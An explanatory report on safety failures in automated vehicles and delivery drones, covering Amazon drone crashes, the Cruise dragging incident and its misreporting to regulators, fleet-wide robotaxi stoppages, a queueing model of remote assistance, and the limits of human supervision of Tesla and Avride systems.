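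The first drone hit the crane at 9:49. The second took off at 9:56 and hit the same crane at 9:58. Both drones were badly damaged, and a battery caught fire on the ground.

Amazon briefly suspended its Arizona service. Delo's *Amazonov dostavni dron zgrmel v garažo*, a Slovenian newspaper report based on CNN's coverage, says the company's own inquiry found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology. Amazon still added procedures, including closer inspections for moving obstacles. Its finding may well be right, but it covers only part of the system. The operation also depended on the skyline staying the same for several hours after each scan, and a mobile crane can go up in 30 minutes.

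Another company's drone, the Pelican Cargo, crashed because of a similar gap. It had no lidar for detecting obstacles and relied on heights that staff entered before the flight. The staff missed one tree about 15 feet taller than its neighbours, and the drone's wing hit it during the descent. The investigators thought lidar or something similar could have detected the tree and aborted the landing (NTSB Reports, 2026).

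Amazon's later crashes are harder to explain as a planning oversight. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable while climbing from a customer's backyard. It then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches to vertical flight and searches for a clear place to land. In February 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports minimal damage, and FLYING notes that the crash raised new doubts about the contingent landing system.

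In November 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed onto a garage in a Detroit suburb, which IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) identifies as Huntington Woods. According to Delo, the drone had just made a delivery and was climbing when it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and spun out of control. Betz (2026) writes in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* that it hit power lines. Nobody was hurt. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the NTSB and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, are investigating.

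Amazon had given some thought to cables. It says its engineers list hazards, including obstacles in a customer's backyard, and build a test for each one. In one test, software stops a motor to check that the MK30 can stay in the air and return. That test may leave out too much, because a cable that tears off a propeller also jolts the drone, and does so close to the ground, where there is little time to recover. Until the investigators report, this is only a guess about why the Michigan drone spun.

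Amazon now makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, according to Delo. At that rate, a mishap that happens once in 100,000 flights would occur about every 17 days.

### The protection that wasn't on the list

Most of these decisions looked harmless at the time. Uber switched off a braking system to prevent radar interference and took a second person out of the car because a tablet could do the logging. Each change also removed a protection, even though protection was not why Uber had the system or the second person. Uber had no formal safety plan then, so nobody had to write down what else each change would remove. Arizona didn't require an application to test, so no outsider asked about this either. The squat switches may be a similar case, although Amazon says it replaced them, which makes this less certain.

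Before removing a part, engineers could list everything it does, including what it does by accident. This is hard because most removals never hurt anyone, and the dangerous ones stand out mainly in hindsight. Keeping every part also causes problems, such as the radar interference in the Volvo. An easier check is to ask what would happen if every other safeguard failed on the same day, which at Uber would have left nothing to stop the car.

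The crane crash came from a different kind of omission. A pilot who keeps a drone in sight can notice a crane, a cable or a child's kite without anyone having listed them beforehand. A company that flies drones beyond the pilot's sight has to find other ways to detect everything the pilot would have seen. Amazon used two rooftop scans a day for part of this.

### US rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight

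Part 107, the basic American rule for small commercial drones, dates from 2016 and generally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that companies need individual waivers to fly beyond sight, and that these are complex to obtain. Amazon's deliveries instead come under Part 135, which covers air carriers, and an FAA exemption. Amazon was flying under that exemption when its drones hit the crane.

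The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, to make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review. The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company, which would need a safety management system and procedures for maintenance and oversight.

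A safety management system is a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls still work. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Uber finish building one, which Uber expected to take four to five years. A good one might have caught the problem with the crane, because somebody would have had to ask how long a rooftop scan stays valid. It might also have forced a review of the software update before it reached customers, although the Pendleton crashes happened on test flights, which are meant to happen before then. But the company still writes its own list of hazards, so mobile cranes will be left off if nobody there thinks of them.

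Technical requirements may not fill this gap. The Western Journal's *You Could See Drones Buzzing All Over the Country* notes that detect-and-avoid systems are mainly meant to keep drones away from crewed aircraft. A drone that avoids helicopters well could still fly into a cable. The old line-of-sight rule would have prevented the Tolleson crashes, but only by forbidding the flights, since the crane stood 1.25 miles from Amazon's base.

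The FAA is also using flight data from a trial programme called BEYOND. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations* reports more than 48,000 flights beyond the operator's line of sight in the first phase, which began in 2020. Amazon now makes that many flights in about eight days, so the trial is as likely as test mileage to miss rare hazards.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, cited the crane crashes when it objected to the proposal. It argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem that the FAA should examine first. The second crash seems easier to prevent, because a rule that grounds nearby drones as soon as one goes missing would work even if nobody had foreseen the crane. Amazon had about seven minutes between the first collision and the second take-off.

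## When the emergency stop does the harm

In Tempe, an earlier stop would very probably have saved Elaine Herzberg. Stopping is usually sensible when a car's software can't interpret the road ahead. But a stopped car also affects the people around it, and sometimes the stop itself, or the manoeuvre to reach a stopping place, causes harm.

### What a safe stop takes for granted

A driverless car that can't continue safely is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the usual definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available.

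A stop gives a person time to work out what to do, but it is safe only if other traffic has room to go around the vehicle, drivers behind can see it in time, and nobody urgently needs that piece of road. These conditions usually hold on a wide, quiet street, but they can fail on an elevated motorway, or in a narrow street when a fire engine has to get through.

Designers also have to decide where the car should stop. If it stops immediately, it may block a lane. If it pulls over first, it has to keep driving when its software is least likely to interpret the situation correctly. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, had programmed its cars to select one of these options after a collision, and in October 2023 one of them pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

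### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off, while a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate, and submitted their reports to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The timeline combines Exponent's findings with Koopman's reconstruction from the same reports.

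| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the Cruise car's lane. The car is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane and enters the Nissan's. The Cruise car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
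| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses continuous track of her. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. The car is travelling at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| +1.78 | The car stops. |
| +1.83 | The car starts moving again with her underneath. |
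| +8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Sources disagree on whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent's summary concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided it. Koopman, citing figures from the body of Exponent's report, writes that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough calculation shows that the margin was small. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 4.2 metres to stop, which left about 2.3 metres to spare. The car would cover that distance in less than 0.3 seconds, and its software took more than 0.5 seconds to command braking.

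Nearly five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would hit each other. It was tracking both mainly as things that might enter the autonomous vehicle's path. A driver who saw a pedestrian stranded in front of a moving car in the next lane might well have slowed down.

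The dragging is easier to judge. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software used the positions it had recorded just before the collision to determine where the impact was. The woman was so low and so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and ordered the car to pull over.

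A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to look for another. If the software had located either the woman or the edge of the lane correctly, the car would probably have stayed still.

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as belonging to a person. The dragging ended only when her body's resistance caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, which the software treated as a problem with the car's movement. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

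Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so the crash falls under ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. Exponent also concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona could have investigated. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed such a quick pull-over because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets. This is conjecture, but it would explain a choice that otherwise looks strange.

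Cruise estimated that its software would cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. At those rates, they had a 5 to 39 percent chance of even one such collision over that distance, so several million miles without one would have been weak evidence that the pull-over was safe.

### What Cruise told the authorities

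At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did see the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. Journalists saw a shorter clip that left out the dragging.

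Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise executives were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Cruise had video that disproved the reports, but when it corrected them, it left out the part of the incident that counted against it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's written reports of 3 and 11 October also omitted the dragging, although the agency had received the video on 3 October. Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November.

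California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with safety drivers (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*). Two days later the company paused its driverless cars everywhere, and on 2 November it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. It had kept its driverless fleet running for three weeks while it studied whether the failure could happen again. Koopman thinks it should have stopped the fleet immediately.

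Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 that November. Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, records that Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The admission seems the better evidence, since Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. However, companies sometimes admit a charge to avoid a trial.

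Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Most harmful stops involve no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car stopped in the road blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin, Texas, that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. Emergency workers had to steer the car out of the way.

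The Austin case is one of 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026 that Tandon and colleagues sort by the part of the driving process that failed. They blame perception when a car doesn't recognise an emergency scene, planning when it chooses a bad place to stop, and control when it stops abruptly or can't clear the road. Many incidents fall into two of these categories. In one account from a 2024 California legislative hearing, a driverless car blocked emergency vehicles and kept police from responding to a mass shooting. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to both planning and control.

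Some of these cars did roughly what their designers intended. Several pulled over because of a storm in Austin, but they stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and police had to move them. The software stopped the cars for safety without adequately accounting for where they would end up.

Human drivers usually get out of the way when they hear a siren or see an officer waving. A driverless car may not recognize the officer's signals, and the officer then has to contact the company's remote staff or learn how to move the car by hand. California reports describe delays of a few minutes, which can be critical for someone who has stopped breathing.

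The 11 incidents come from news stories, official complaints and hearings, so they can't be used to estimate how often such stops happen. They include the Cruise crash and a food delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. In some of the others, a car kept moving when it should have stopped. Tandon and colleagues call the sample small and note that companies and public bodies use separate reporting systems. Without a common record, nobody can say how often a city's fleet delays ambulances.

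### When a whole fleet stops

A city can cope with an occasional stranded car. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck for ten minutes once in every 100 hours of driving, independently of the others. On average, fewer than two will be stuck at any moment, and the chance of 100 being stuck at once is effectively zero.

The calculation does not hold in a common-cause failure, when a single fault or event stops many cars at once. Driverless cars in a fleet share software, maps and remote staff, so a situation that stops one is likely to stop others. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked access to part of it. Two much larger failures followed.

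On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the outage caused a sudden spike in these requests. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

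Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, and some blocked others. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he heard that they were also obstructing emergency vehicles, so he called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the company suspended service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

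Before Waymo explained what happened, experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile phone service. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that possibility too, and suggested that the company might also have mishandled a surge of requests. Waymo's account supports the second idea. But Waymo gave no figures for the number of requests, the staff on duty or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether lost connections also contributed.

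Waymo reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that they could handle most of those junctions. The count is less informative about the jam, because a car that crosses 20 junctions and then blocks the next for half an hour still adds 20 successes to the total.

The company had anticipated dark signals and introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. They worked in smaller outages, but the company seems not to have prepared for so many cars reaching so many dark signals at once. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that this was not an unusual case, because California "loses power all the time".

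**Wuhan, March 2026.** On the evening of 31 March, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on major roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Some were on elevated roads in moving traffic. The available accounts have different origins:

- *Police:* they reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which puts the number of cars affected at 100 or more.
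- *Press:* the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a range of 80 to 100 cars and describes several rear-end collisions. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the phone in the car brought effective help until traffic police arrived.
- *Company:* Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended the service across the area.

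凤凰网 also reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a programmed stop on the spot. This explanation is plausible, but the article names no source for it, and none of these accounts attributes it to Baidu or the police. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China then suspended new robotaxi licences, but it describes only a "major system failure".

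If the lost connection was the cause in Wuhan, Baidu's cars couldn't reach the computers they depended on, whereas Waymo's staff in San Francisco received more requests than they could answer. Hiring more remote staff would then have helped in San Francisco but not in Wuhan. The rear-end collisions also show that stopping in a fast lane is dangerous, even if nobody was hurt this time.

### How a queue can stop most of a fleet

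An invented example shows how quickly remote staff can fall behind. A company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote staff. Each can answer one request a minute, so together they can answer 20. A car that sends a request waits in the road until somebody answers.

On a normal day, each car sends one request per hour of driving. That makes at most 1,000 requests an hour, or about 17 a minute, which the staff can handle. If the requests arrive at random, a car typically waits only a few seconds in the queue.

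Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. With all 1,000 cars moving, they would send 100 requests a minute. The staff can still answer only 20, so the queue grows. It stops growing only when so many cars are waiting that the rest send just 20 requests a minute. If M is the number of cars still moving and T is the driving time between requests in minutes, this happens when:

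M / T = 20

With T at ten minutes, M is 200. The other 800 cars are stopped in the road. The staff release 20 of them a minute, so each car waits an average of 800 / 20 = 40 minutes before it is allowed to drive for another ten minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About 980 | About 20 | About 1 minute |
| 40 minutes | 800 | 200 | 10 minutes |
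| 30 minutes | 600 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |

The system fails suddenly. The staff can keep up until the driving time between requests falls to about 49 minutes, not much below the normal hour. A manager who saw cars waiting only a few seconds might think there was plenty of spare capacity. Once the power fails, half the fleet is standing still within about ten minutes, which leaves little time to call in more staff.

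Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 600 cars stopped, and the company would need about 90 staff to keep up. The company would do better to make the cars less dependent on help. If their software could safely handle four out of five situations in which they ask for help during the power cut, each car would send a request only every 50 minutes, and the original 20 staff could just about keep up.

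The real situation could be worse than the example. Stopped cars obstruct other cars, which may then ask for help too. Even after a car gets an answer, another car may be blocking it. Smith points out that clearing such a jam can require staff to free particular cars first, which is hard if the company's system handles every car separately. Cars that waited at the kerb would cause far less trouble, however long the queue was.

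### Why crash rates don't show this risk

Companies usually describe their safety record in crashes per million miles. A car that blocks an ambulance doesn't add to that figure unless there is a crash. NHTSA's reporting order covers specified crashes, so a long obstruction with no collision can fall outside it, even if a patient dies because of the delay.

A disastrous day of stalled cars can leave a fleet's annual crash rate almost unchanged. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, for a total of 36.5 million miles a year. If they all spend one day stuck in junctions and nobody runs into them, the fleet loses 0.3 percent of its annual mileage and records no extra crashes.

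The risk of a jam during a citywide blackout is also hard to estimate, because each blackout tests the whole fleet only once, however many cars are on the road. Ordinary driving, by contrast, provides many separate tests of how a car responds to pedestrians. If a fleet had come through five similar blackouts without a jam, the 95 percent upper bound on p, the chance of a jam in the next one, would still be 45 percent, from (1 − p)^5 = 0.05. Adding cars also makes the earlier blackouts a poorer guide, because a larger fleet can overwhelm staff who coped with a smaller one.

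More useful figures would include how many cars were stopped in traffic at once, how long they took to clear, and how close the number of requests came to the most staff could answer. Cities would also need to record when a stopped car delayed an emergency crew.

### Proposed remedies

After a collision, Koopman wants a car to stay still until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone under the car. He thinks a short wait for remote staff would usually be worth the extra congestion, and that those staff should call the emergency services immediately if they suspect an injury. In San Francisco, a bystander made the call, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. Cruise made a narrower fix, updating the collision software so that a car would have remained stationary in the October crash.

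Waiting for a person is a poor general rule, though, because long waits caused the jam during the blackout. A car that may have hit someone should stay where it is, but one that is only unsure about a dark traffic signal should be able to cross carefully or pull over without help.

Smith has argued for years that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at Level 3, because it still needs a person to resolve the situation. Under such a standard, a company could not count a stop as safe just because the car was no longer moving. China's draft national standard takes a related approach and would, according to 凤凰网, require a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

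Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests. But it also changes the behaviour of every car at once, so a mistake in the outage information could cause many cars to fail in the same way. The company would need to check what its cars do when the information is wrong, for example when a signal still works in an area marked as having no power.

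Tandon and colleagues recommend better recognition of officers' gestures and spoken instructions. They cite one system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but it was tested in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, rain or a partly hidden officer could make recognition much harder. They also discuss letting remote staff drive cars directly, which could clear a blocked street but would depend on a working network.

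Cities need plans for the failures that remain. Smith calls for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and too few crews to retrieve stranded cars. He wants local officials involved because they often know the most but have the least power. Lurie asked for a direct line to Waymo during emergencies. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should run mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. One useful drill would be to cut the link to remote staff without warning and count how many cars get out of the traffic lanes.

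## Human supervisors as the safeguard

Companies often test self-driving cars on public roads before the software is good enough to drive alone, using a safety driver to catch its mistakes. Tesla relies on a similar arrangement when it sells driver assistance to the public, but the car's owner supervises the software.

The case for relying on a human supervisor often assumes that the supervisor's catch rate is fixed, but it can fall as the software improves. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and the supervisor catches 99 percent of them. A mistake then gets past both once in 100,000 miles. Now suppose engineers make the software ten times better, so that it errs once in 10,000 miles, and the supervisor gets bored and catches only 90 percent. A mistake still gets past both once in 100,000 miles.

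### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervisors might get worse as machines improve. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave people with the rest. That often includes the hardest job, stepping in when something has gone wrong.

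Supervisors also lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced plant operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the plant's output swing around its target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. People who only watch also know less about what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up just before a crash has only a second or two to understand the situation.

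Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A driver in traffic has more to look at than someone watching a dial, but the software mistakes a supervisor is looking for may be weeks apart. Bainbridge also expected people to stop checking automation that had worked well for a long time. The safety driver in Tempe, who was streaming a television show, is an extreme example of inattention.

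If Bainbridge is right, human supervision is weakest when software is almost good enough, because mistakes are too rare to keep supervisors alert and in practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

### Experiments with silent failures

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian keeps driving smoothly and gives no alarm, which researchers call a silent failure.

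Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Each driver met six silent failures on a city route, which half drove by day and half at night. Three of the failures involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, the hazard was hidden at first, for example behind a parked vehicle.

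Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15 percent. The odds of taking over were about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view and about 15 times lower at night. The night estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 40. Drivers also reacted 0.6 seconds later at night.

Real supervisors would probably do worse. Every driver had practised a silent failure beforehand and then faced six in one session, whereas a car owner might not see one for months. The researchers also counted a takeover as successful once the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Drivers did this an average of 1.1 seconds before the car would have crashed. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in that time and needs about 12 metres to stop under hard braking, so a driver who reacted much later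 than average could have been counted as successful and still crashed. However, people in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may have made them less careful.

The study was designed mainly to test displays projected onto the driver's view of the road. One drew boxes around the objects the software had detected, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. During a failure, the driver's only clue from the car was a missing box or a path running through a pedestrian.

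| Display | Change in rated awareness | Change in trust | Direct effect on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | +0.6 (average score 5.2) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Planned path | Not significant | +16 (average score 46) | Not significant |
| Both | Not significant | +21 | Not significant |

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation and therefore more likely to take over. Their statistical model supports this, but the drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted. A driver who has just failed to react to a pedestrian may report low awareness because of that failure. The study was small, with 12 drivers per display and a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the displays may work better than they appeared to in this study.

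The increase in trust is more worrying, because drivers reported it after the software had failed, and drivers who trust the car more may supervise it less closely.

Wang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on silent failures. Louw and colleagues found that drivers doing another task reacted more slowly when lane-keeping failed and strayed further from their lane. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later than when driving the car themselves. A good driver may therefore be noticeably worse at supervising a car that drives itself than at driving.

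### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it whenever it is on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

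Many of the drivers had time to react. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a group of 135 incidents, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had passed Tesla's checks on their attention.

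Autopilot's design also made supervision harder. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while rival systems paused and resumed. In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have unknowingly switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA concluded that the mismatch between weak attention checks and a permissive system had created a "critical safety gap".

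These findings explain how supervision fails but can't be used to estimate how often, because crash files leave out every occasion when an owner braked in time. The files also miss many crashes, since Tesla mostly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023. The recall's software update made alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99 percent of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

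That figure measures delivery of the update, which may not have solved the problem. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA opened a further investigation after 20 more crashes and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. A Digital Trends timeline that runs to October 2026 lists no outcome for that investigation.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a separate Level 2 system. The Associated Press article *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) lists three other federal investigations of Tesla's self-driving software that were open in September 2026. They concern crashes in poor visibility, traffic violations such as running red lights, and late crash reports.

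The visibility investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can seek a recall. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system failed to detect that common road conditions had impaired its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These failures give the driver little or no warning, and they tend to happen when the driver can't see well either.

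Some owners aren't watching at all. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of both systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports that the member, Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers. Tesla uses a cabin camera to check drivers' eyes, but its manual warns that this doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes.

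On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but according to Digital Trends, they had not independently confirmed that the system was active.

### Sixteen crashes with an operator aboard

Trained staff, like Tesla owners, do not always prevent crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin that involved cars from Avride, which runs robotaxis on Uber's platform in Dallas. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck stationary objects. An operator was in the driver's seat every time. The crashes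 caused property damage and one alleged minor injury.

Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that only one of the crash accounts noted an attempt by the operator to intervene. This seems to count against supervision as a safeguard, since an attentive operator should notice a stopped vehicle ahead. But an operator may have reacted without anyone recording it, and Jones adds that in some of the crashes other drivers turned into the robotaxis, perhaps too late for anyone to respond.

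The number of crashes that operators prevented is missing. If they prevented 300 and missed 16, they caught about 95 percent of the potential crashes, but if they prevented only 16, they caught half. Avride could help settle this by publishing how often its operators took over and what the car would probably have done otherwise.

### What supervision can add

A prevented crash usually leaves no police report, so supervisors get little credit for preventing it. The simulator results give some idea of their value. The software missed the hazard in all 218 events, and drivers at least began to respond in about 85 percent of them. At that rate, a supervisor cuts the number of software mistakes that get no response by a factor of nearly seven.

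That could be enough for software that is already close to human performance, but it would be far too little for a car that would kill someone every 100,000 miles without supervision. To match the American rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles, the supervisor would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 deaths. Frequent mistakes might keep the supervisor alert, but are very unlikely to keep them alert enough to do that.

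Better working conditions should help supervisors catch more failures. The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to keep safety drivers' turns at the wheel short. Bainbridge also recommended letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, which a safety driver can do by driving, and using simulators to practise rare events. Her case for these remedies rests more on reasoning and industrial experience than on trials with cars, so it's hard to say how many crashes they would prevent.

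After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that track a driver's gaze. Such cameras can detect closed eyes or a glance at a phone, but they are less able to detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that operators who are required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She rejected faking failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the machine. That objection is weaker for a test car, where some distrust is useful.

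It may help more to give people a narrower task, such as answering one question about a car that is waiting safely at the kerb, instead of watching the road for hours. This depends on requests not overwhelming the staff, as they did in San Francisco. Sudden hazards leave no time to ask a person. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the system.

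### Minneapolis and the person in every robotaxi

On 1 October 2026, the Minneapolis City Council voted 7 to 6 to require a person in every robotaxi. FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto* reports that this person would have to be a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and that the company would have to pay them at least the minimum wage. Waymo called the requirement a "de-facto ban". Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports that on 15 October the council fell short of the nine votes needed to override him.

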